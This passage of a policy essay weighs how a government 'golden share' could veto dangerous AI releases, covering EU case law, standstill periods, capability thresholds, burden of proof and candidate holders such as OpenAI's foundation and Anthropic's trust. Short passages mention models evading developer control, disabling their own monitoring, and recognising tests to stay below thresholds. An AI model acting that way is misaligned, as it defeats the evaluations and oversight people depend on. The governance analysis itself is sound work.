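These judgments bind only EU member states. France would have to respect them if it wanted a golden share in Mistral, the Paris-based AI developer. The judgments do not limit the US government, and they stopped applying to Britain when it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020.

The rulings concern investment, not safety. *Turn of the Tide*, a commentary on the 2002 judgments, describes how the court used the free movement of capital to examine rules that shielded privatised companies from integrated financial markets. In the Belgian case, the judges asked whether the government had restricted investors more than it needed to, but did not test whether its golden shares would keep gas flowing in a crisis. A golden share created for AI safety could likewise meet every legal condition and still fail because its holder couldn't recognise a dangerous model.

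American drafters could nevertheless adopt the court's conditions voluntarily. A rule that tells investors when the government may intervene also gives a judge something to hold the government to. For an AI company, the cases suggest the following checklist:

1. **Purpose.** Name the harms that the veto exists to prevent, and exclude economic aims such as protecting jobs or favouring domestic suppliers.
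2. **Decisions and assets.** List them specifically. "Publishing the weights of a covered model" would do, but "strategic decisions about AI" would not.
3. **Trigger.** Describe the facts that the holder must find, such as a stated result on a named test, as well as the kind of danger.
4. **Initiative.** Let the company make its own decision, and require the holder to act if it wants to stop it.
5. **Deadline.** Allow the company to go ahead if the holder has not objected in time.
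6. **Reasons.** Make the holder explain in writing how the evidence about this particular model satisfies the trigger.
7. **Review.** Let the company ask a court to suspend or cancel the objection.
8. **Binding limits.** Put all of this in the charter, since a minister can abandon a policy or a promise.
9. **Equal treatment.** Apply the same rules whatever the nationality of the company's investors.
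10. **Necessity.** Include a power only if a weaker one would not prevent the harm.

U.S. Steel's charter would do badly on these conditions, mainly because it has no trigger and no deadline. The draft list of AI decisions would do better, but its veto over training runs might fail the necessity condition because notice alone would usually be enough.

The necessity condition could also count against having a golden share at all. In the Greek judgment, the court repeated its earlier view that governments could protect energy supplies by imposing duties on companies, which interferes less than approving who may buy their shares. If a safety law could likewise prevent the same harm with less interference, an EU government would have trouble justifying a golden share.

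### Published weights and the standstill

The court's preference for a right of opposition is a problem for AI. If a Belgian company sold a pipeline and the minister objected two weeks later, a court could still cancel the sale, but an objection two weeks after a developer published a model's weights would come too late.

Prior approval would avoid this, and the court has never ruled it out completely. In the French and Portuguese judgments of 2002, it said that a government may require prior approval if a less restrictive measure, such as a declaration after the event, could not achieve the same aim. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a government would have a better argument here than France had over Elf. But under prior approval the holder can stop a release by not answering, and then it never has to give reasons and the company has no decision to challenge in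 court.

A short standstill would address the fact that publishing weights is irreversible, while still requiring the holder to act if it wanted to stop publication. The company would notify the holder of its decision to publish and wait for a fixed period. If the holder didn't object, the company could publish the day after the period ended. If the holder objected, with reasons, the weights would stay private while the company went to court. Embraer's 30-day rule works roughly this way. If a standstill protects the public as well as prior approval does, a government can hardly claim that it needs prior approval.

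The Belgian case gives some support to the view that the court would treat a standstill as a form of prior approval. Belgium defended its 21-day procedure partly by saying that the notice did not suspend anything, and the judges stressed that the company needed no prior approval. But they also accepted the procedure for board decisions, in which a request from the government's representatives suspended the decision while the minister considered it.

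The Greek law was closer to a standstill. After making a decision, the company needed an authorisation, which it received automatically if the minister did not answer within 30 days. The court treated this as control after the event and called it less restrictive than the Greek rule requiring advance approval for share purchases. It struck down the 30-day procedure because the grounds for objecting were vague, but did not criticise the wait.

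The court objected to the rule on buying shares because it took effect before the company had made any decision that could threaten supplies. A developer that gives notice of a plan to publish particular weights has already made a comparable decision, and the holder of the golden share can examine the finished model. A short standstill with a precise trigger therefore has a good chance of passing the European test, although the court has not ruled on a standstill for an irreversible act.

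The Belgian procedure would need one change. It suspended a board decision only after the government's representatives asked, and they had four working days to ask. A developer could publish its weights on the first of those days. For a decision to publish weights, the suspension has to start as soon as the board decides and last until the notice period ends.

Belgium's 21 days would be a reasonable starting point. The period should start only when the holder has the final model and the company's test results. Otherwise the holder could lose two weeks waiting for the files, or examine a version that the company later changes. To protect the company from an official who delays the start by asking for one more document, the charter could list the required documents. It could also allow a single extension of, say, ten days if testers have found a specific sign of danger. A developer that published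 the weights of two covered models a year would then wait between 42 and 62 days in total, and could use much of that time to prepare the releases.

A fixed period also puts pressure on the holder. If testers discover a danger on day 25, when the weights are already public, the holder can do nothing about it. A cautious official might therefore object whenever the tests were inconclusive, and routine objections after each standstill would amount to a ban. A longer period would reduce this pressure but bring the delay closer to that of prior approval.

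The court case that follows an objection could delay publication longer than the standstill itself. If a judge allowed publication while the case continued, a later ruling for the holder could not undo the release of the weights, so the suspension should normally last until the judgment. But a model can lose much of its commercial value in six months, so a weak objection could succeed in practice if the court is slow. The charter could make the objection lapse unless the holder files its evidence within a few days, and both sides could agree in advance to an expedited hearing.

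Most of the other decisions on the draft list don't need such a long wait. A developer that offers a model through its own service can withdraw it, so a shorter standstill would be enough if the holder could also object later, when new evidence appeared. There is still reason for some standstill before a public release, because a user who has already obtained instructions for a weapon will keep them after the model is withdrawn. A training run would rarely need a standstill, since the company can halt it at any point. Giving a copy of the weights to another company needs the full period, since nobody can be certain that the recipient has deleted every copy.

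The holder should also be able to end a standstill early. If users find a way around a model's safeguards on the developer's own service, the developer may want to replace that model with a safer but more capable one. Making the developer wait three weeks would keep the more dangerous model in use.

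## Deciding what evidence justifies a veto

During the standstill, the holder has to decide whether the evidence about a model justifies an objection. A charter that allowed objections to any "unsafe" model would give the holder little guidance. Every general-purpose model does some harm, if only by giving a few people wrong medical advice, so an official could truthfully call any of them unsafe.

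Safety also depends on how the company offers the model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. A holder looking for an "unsafe" model wouldn't know which of the two to judge.

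A better trigger is a condition the holder can show has been met, such as a likely catastrophe, a test result above a set threshold, a breach of the developer's own safety framework, or a finding by an independent evaluator.

### Likely catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

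- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage under the New York text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) or California's law. A safety share should copy that rule, because otherwise the holder could treat a stock market panic after a release as a catastrophe.

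Both states use the definition to decide what developers must assess and report, but neither forbids developers from releasing a model that poses such a risk. The New York legislature's first version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement she signed in March 2026 has no such ban.

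OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than the states do. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's definition but would not meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A charter therefore has to state its own figures.

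The state definition would work well as a limit on the veto's purpose, because the holder could not use it to block a model for putting accountants out of work or criticising the president. It would work less well as the whole trigger, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. If "likely" means a better than even chance, the holder could almost never object. It could not block a model that posed a 1% chance of a pandemic killing a million people, even though that risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. If any "foreseeable and material" risk is enough, a cautious official could find one in most powerful models.

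The holder should instead have to prove facts about the present, such as what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Britain's 2021 Act similarly requires the minister to find that a risk probably exists, not that the harm will probably happen.

### Capability thresholds and the evidence from biology

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's framework has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's framework also distinguishes helping novices create known threats from helping experts create new ones.

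Some models on sale have already passed the lower threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, had CB-1 capabilities, and it released the same model to the public as Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. A charter that blocked every model with CB-1 capabilities would have stopped that release regardless of its safeguards. When a developer offers a model through its own service, the trigger should therefore depend on what users can get from the model despite the safeguards. Before a developer publishes weights, testers should examine the model without safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

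It is hard to measure how much help a model gives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

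In the trial, the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Because the range is so wide, the trial would not have been enough evidence for a holder who had to prove substantial help or for a developer who had to rule it out.

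The results also came out about six months after the experiment ended, and by then developers had released newer models. A holder with a 21-day standstill can't wait for a trial like this one.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 more quickly in November 2026, and relied more on opinion. It had teams use the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic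 concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these releases, agreed with the conclusion but not the method. He called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

A charter could answer his question with a numerical limit, which would look objective in a contract, but the decision could depend on which measure the drafters chose. If the limit had been ten working days of expert effort saved, Opus 5.5 would have passed and Mythos 5.2 would have failed. If it had been a feasibility score of 5 out of 10, both would have passed on the results of the same exercise.

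*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that in one automated test Anthropic gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could make the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic had also reported no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The reviewers expected tests that depend on slow expert judgement to become less practical as models improve faster.

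A charter that relies on a test score should specify how the testers run the test, including how much computing power and which tools the model gets. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by testing its model badly.

As in biology, the uncertainty about how much AI speeds up AI research is as large as the distance to the threshold. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In April, Anthropic (2026) had said the threshold meant a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, though it had updated the threshold by August. Even if METR's estimate and the April threshold measure the same thing, the estimate is too uncertain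 to settle whether the true figure is above two.

### Breach of the developer's own framework

California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must include thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, which each company sets itself. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework and up to $3 million for later ones. Those fines are small for a company that earns billions, so a veto would give developers a much stronger reason to comply.

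A court could review this trigger fairly easily by comparing what the company promised with what it did. The charter would have to exclude trivial breaches, and could do this by counting only those that could have changed the result of a safety assessment. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The delay would not justify blocking a release, but the weak testing could have hidden a dangerous ability.

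The larger problem is that the developer can rewrite the standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with version 3.4. Version 3.3, issued in May, changed the CB-2 threshold, though Anthropic called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that the model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

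The next month Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that might have been enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons to change the wording, since a threshold should describe the danger that matters. But if a safety share had relied on the framework, the company would have changed the holder's powers shortly before a difficult case.

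The draft list's veto over weakening a safety commitment would help here, because the holder would judge each release against the latest version of the framework that it had had a chance to oppose. A charter should also specify how to treat commitments that depend on what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists protections that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do, including those for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. If a framework let a developer drop some other protection because a rival lacked it, doing so would not breach the framework.

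Even a framework that never changed would be a poor trigger for a veto on its own, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

### A finding by an independent evaluator

An outside evaluator with no product to sell could judge all of this. The state laws require large developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the developer normally chooses the evaluators and decides what they can see.

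OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal rules would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. As the Institute for Security and Technology explains, the center would evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it could not block anything. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A safety share could give the center's findings more force, because the holder could base an objection on them.

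The institute also points out that a private auditor hired and paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, and that few private firms are qualified to do this work. It suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Its most important warning is that whoever writes the tests decides what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, the center would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates.

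The developer should still run the first tests, because it knows the model best and can start before training ends. An evaluator that the developer did not choose should then repeat the tests relevant to the veto trigger, using its own questions. The evaluator needs access to the model both with and without safeguards.

The charter could require both a finding from this evaluator and a separate decision by the holder for a veto. An official who disliked a model's politics then could not block it unless the evaluator had found a listed danger. The holder could also choose not to veto a model despite such a finding, for example because hospitals needed it to respond to an epidemic.

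### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Experts can reach a clear finding only if the question they have to answer is clear. For example, Microsoft's investments in OpenAI gave it rights to use the company's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, which a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018 defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board could therefore deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to a system by deciding that it met this definition, even though almost nobody agreed on how to apply it.

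In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also adopted a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply that test, but it measures profit rather than what the systems can do, so a company could pass it by selling enough ordinary chatbots.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms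 again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieved.

The panel prevented OpenAI from making the finding alone, and a safety share needs a similar protection. But experts asked to decide whether a system is "AGI" or "unsafe" will repeat the original disagreement. They could more easily agree on whether people using a model completed more of the listed laboratory steps than people using only the internet. The fixed dates probably did more than the panel to reduce the conflict, because less money then depended on the answer. Fixed dates do not suit a safety veto, because a dangerous model may be just as dangerous after any date the charter picks.

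### Who must prove what, and how surely

Even a precise trigger needs a rule for doubtful evidence. If tests leave a 40% chance that a model can give the forbidden kind of help, whether a veto is justified depends on who has the burden of proof and how sure that side must be. Courts do not attach exact percentages to their standards, so the figures in this table only illustrate how the standards differ.

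| Who has to prove what | Standard | Result at a 40% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Holder: the model is dangerous | Reasonable suspicion (25%) | Blocked |
| Holder: the model is dangerous | More likely than not (over 50%) | Released |
| Holder: the model is dangerous | Clear and convincing (75%) | Released |
| Company: the model is not dangerous | More likely than not (over 50%) | Released |
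| Company: the model is not dangerous | Clear and convincing (75%) | Blocked |

Under the middle standard, the model is released regardless of who bears the burden of proof. The burden matters more when the standard is high or when the tests are too poor for anyone to assign a probability.

American law has precedents for both arrangements. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe approval systems, such as those for aircraft and medicines, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. But when the government tries to stop someone from publishing protected speech, it usually has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect that stricter test to apply to a law that classified AI research. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, and that courts would probably uphold a well-designed approval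 system for releases.

For a release through the developer's own service, the holder should have to show that the trigger is more likely than not to be met. The developer can withdraw the model later, so wrongly allowing the release is usually less harmful. A lower standard would also make the veto easy to misuse, because an official can find grounds to suspect almost any new model. Reasonable suspicion should be enough only for the single ten-day extension of the standstill, which gives the evaluator time to repeat a worrying test.

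The developer should carry the burden of proof when it wants to publish weights, because it holds most of the evidence and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The holder would still have to object in time and explain which listed danger concerned it. The developer would then have to show that the model, without safeguards, was more likely than not below the threshold. If the tests were inconclusive, the weights would stay private until better tests were available. This rule would be hard on developers who publish their models openly, so the charter should limit it to models that come close to a threshold on an agreed screening test.

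### Dangers the charter does not list

A more precise trigger is easier to check but can miss more dangers. A judge can easily check whether a model scored 83 on a test with a limit of 80. But if no test in the charter measures a model's dangerous ability, the holder has no ground for objecting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could stay below every threshold in the charter.

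A general clause covering "any comparable risk" would fill the gap but restore much of the discretion that British ministers had. Leaving the details for later is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and that the definition of those incidents was still unsettled four years later.

A compromise would be to let the holder object temporarily over unlisted dangers. The evaluator would first have to describe a specific result, such as a model disabling its own monitoring in a realistic exercise, and explain how it could lead to a catastrophe as defined in the charter. The holder could then delay the release once, for up to 60 days. During that time the evaluator would design a test for the new danger, and the company and the holder would try to agree on a threshold. If they could not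 agree, an arbitrator would set one. The objection would lapse unless the model exceeded the threshold.

Sixty days is long enough to hurt a company whose rivals release new models several times a year, so even a temporary objection could serve as a threat. Requiring the evaluator's finding reduces that risk, provided the holder cannot choose or dismiss the evaluator. The delay may also be too short for a danger that takes months to understand, in which case the company would release the model before anyone could reliably test for that danger.

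## Choosing who holds the share

An evaluator can report that a model gives substantial help with a weapon, but the holder of the share still has to decide whether to object before the standstill ends. The holder needs enough expertise to understand a technical report in about three weeks, and enough independence to resist both the company and politicians. The public also needs a way to remove a holder who does the job badly, though a politician could misuse that power to remove a good holder.

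Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, argues that the US government should obtain a golden share in the leading AI companies to gain regulatory control over them. He doesn't specify which part of the government would hold it, though a president, a minister and a specialist agency could use the same veto very differently.

### Presidents and ministers

A head of government can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. That is the best argument for a clause like the one in U.S. Steel's charter that names President Trump. But a president has little time to read test results and many reasons besides safety to care about a model. He may want the company to build in a state he needs to win, or dislike how its chatbot describes him. Voters judge him on hundreds of issues and are unlikely to remove him over one bad veto.

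A minister has specialist staff and, in a parliamentary system, has to answer questions about particular decisions. The public knows a good deal about the Britoil bargain because MPs questioned Nigel Lawson about it. But their questions didn't stop him from making it, and a prime minister can dismiss a minister who refuses to make such a bargain.

In the United States, the Commerce Department is the obvious choice to hold a safety share because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. But Commerce also promotes American business, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened to use the U.S. Steel share. The department would bring useful expertise but very little independence.

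### American agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent agency used to be the standard American answer to this problem. From 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from firing the heads of some agencies except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The court ended that protection for most regulators in June 2026.

The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three, holding that the president must be able to dismiss at will any official who exercises executive power, and overruled the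 1935 decision.

The justices described the FTC's power as executive because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and enforces laws, but they did not define the limits of executive power. An agency that blocked AI releases to protect the public would be doing work similar to the FTC's. Its lawyers could argue that it was only using a shareholder's rights, like a private investor, but that argument would be hard to sustain if Congress had created the agency and told it when to object.

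The court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day, it refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the majority compared the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that operated independently of the president. Federal Reserve governors therefore keep their protection. The president has to explain the evidence against a governor and give them a chance to respond before dismissing them. A new AI agency would have no such history to justify the same protection.

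The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* considers similar protections at the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission legally precarious. It also notes that the court left open whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", the officials whom agency heads appoint. Congress might use that opening to create a protected post for the person who holds the share. But the president could still replace the agency head with someone willing to cut the holder's staff and budget.

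Congress can still require commissioners to have relevant expertise or to come from both parties. Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced eleven days before the *Slaughter* ruling, would allow no more than four of its seven commissioners to come from one party. That rule limits whom the president may appoint, but it does not stop him from dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

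Vacancies can leave an agency unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. If a safety commission had too few members to object, every standstill would expire and every release would go ahead.

*Slaughter* applies only in the United States. Britain, for example, could give a safety share to a regulator and pass a law preventing ministers from dismissing its head over a policy disagreement.

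### OpenAI's safety committee

A private body can hold the share without its members being subject to dismissal by the president. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a private body special rights over the company, partly for safety.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money from investors through a subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares and a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

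The restructuring needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. State law makes both officials responsible for protecting charitable assets, so either could have gone to court. They agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments, including one to keep the company in California.

Under the Delaware conditions, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board.

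OpenAI's committee comes closest to a safety veto at a frontier developer. It has direct power over releases and can see the company's evidence. But when the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also on the company's board. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. The Foundation's board also chooses its own new members, so nobody outside OpenAI can replace the committee if it approves everything.

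The Foundation's powers are fairly safe from investors, because Delaware law generally prevents other shareholders from removing the special rights of its class of shares without the Foundation's consent. The company must also notify Delaware's attorney general before significantly changing its governance. The attorney general can then ask questions or go to court, but the conditions do not let either state block a model.

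The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman showed how difficult such powers can be to use. The nonprofit's directors fired him as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who fired him left the board. Blocking one release would upset employees much less than losing the chief executive, but a holder whose position depends on the company's goodwill may still hesitate to block a product that staff have spent a year building.

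In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards, which would extend one part of OpenAI's arrangement to other companies. Such a committee could act quickly and would understand the product, but its members would still be directors with duties to the company. The government would need some other body to stop a release that the whole board supported.

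### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic splits control between a trust and its founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a public sale of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Before the sale closes, a company owned by seven co-founders will receive the only Class F share, which will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has any claim on profits.

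The trust cannot veto a release. The trustees elect directors, and if they thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade those directors to stop it. They could replace any who refused. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's power is much broader than a safety veto, since a majority of the board can replace the chief executive, but it is an awkward way to stop one release within three weeks.

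A vacancy can also suspend the trust's control over the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats in early October but had filled only three of them. While the fourth was empty, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between its three directors and the other three. The charter containing a safety share should name a substitute to act whenever the holder's position is vacant.

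The trustees are distinguished, but not mainly for work on AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit a body that mainly chooses directors, but one that had to judge evidence about pathogens would need its own technical staff.

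The founders' share can block almost anything that requires a shareholder vote, such as a merger, because it carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders decide by majority, so any four of the seven can control those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes, so a merger the public shareholders supported by 60% to 40% would pass. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

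Insiders may still be able to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who designed the trust, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

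The pre-sale charter that loops describes seemed more protective. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But a separate agreement, which Anthropic has not published, governs the trust and would probably contain any procedure for dissolving it. If a trust or foundation held a safety share, the protection against amendment would have to cover the holder's governing agreement as well as the company's charter. Otherwise the company's owners could rewrite the holder's instructions without changing the share itself.

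### Yandex's Public Interest Foundation

Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, gave narrow vetoes to a foundation in 2019. Its parent company was registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq, and some Russian politicians worried about foreign control. Since 2009 the state-controlled bank Sberbank had held a special share that let it stop anyone from acquiring more than 25% of Yandex. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's share price fell sharply.

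Yandex and the authorities reached a compromise, and the member of parliament withdrew his bill. Yandex set up the Public Interest Foundation, which took over Sberbank's share and had a board drawn from universities, business organisations and Yandex itself. The foundation could block any investor from reaching a 10% stake. It also nominated two directors of the Dutch parent, through whom it could block a short list of other decisions, including sales of important intellectual property and transfers of Russian users' data abroad. In certain emergencies it could temporarily replace the head of the main Russian subsidiary. It had no say in ordinary business decisions.

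The foundation's powers were much narrower than those of the U.S. Steel share, and they calmed investors for a while. But the Russian government had other ways to influence Yandex. A law that took effect in January 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless the stories came from registered media, so Yandex's news service relied on outlets the state could control. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the service mostly showed users the official account of the war. Yandex sold the service that September to VK, an internet company with close ties to the state.

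In February 2024 the Dutch parent agreed to sell all its Russian businesses, which produced more than 95% of the group's revenue. A group of Russian investors, including Yandex managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil, paid about $5 billion. The price reflected the discount of at least 50% that Russia imposed on sellers from countries it considered unfriendly. The deal closed in July 2024, and the parent, renamed Nebius, now rents out computing power for AI. After the sale, the foundation had no Russian business to protect through its special share in the Dutch company.

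The foundation's vetoes were meant to prevent foreign control of Yandex and could not protect it from the Russian state. Similarly, an independent holder could prevent a president from misusing a safety share, but not from threatening a developer's government contracts. Yandex also accepted the foundation to avoid a worse law, so the government that wanted the safeguard strongly influenced how the company designed it.

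### When the holder profits

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust mostly avoids. The Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time, and much of what it can spend on charity depends on OpenAI's share price. If its safety committee blocks a valuable model, the Foundation becomes poorer. Anthropic's filing, by contrast, describes its trustees as financially disinterested.

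A government with an equity stake would be in the Foundation's position. If it owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and blocking a model reduced the company's value by 4%, the government's stake would lose $2 billion in value. An official might block the model anyway, but the finance ministry would have a reason to complain, and the company would certainly bring up the loss.

Owning shares has already given American officials a reason to promote a company's products. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Lutnick later called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel for their chips. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the hosts, suspected that Altman had offered the government 5% of OpenAI in the hope of similar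 help. Avi-Yonah quotes two former officials who asked whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* cites Norway, whose national wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. It argues that these holdings have not made the companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its action on climate change. But Norway would depend heavily on oil even if its fund owned no oil shares, so the example is stronger evidence about governments that rely on an industry for money than about share ownership.

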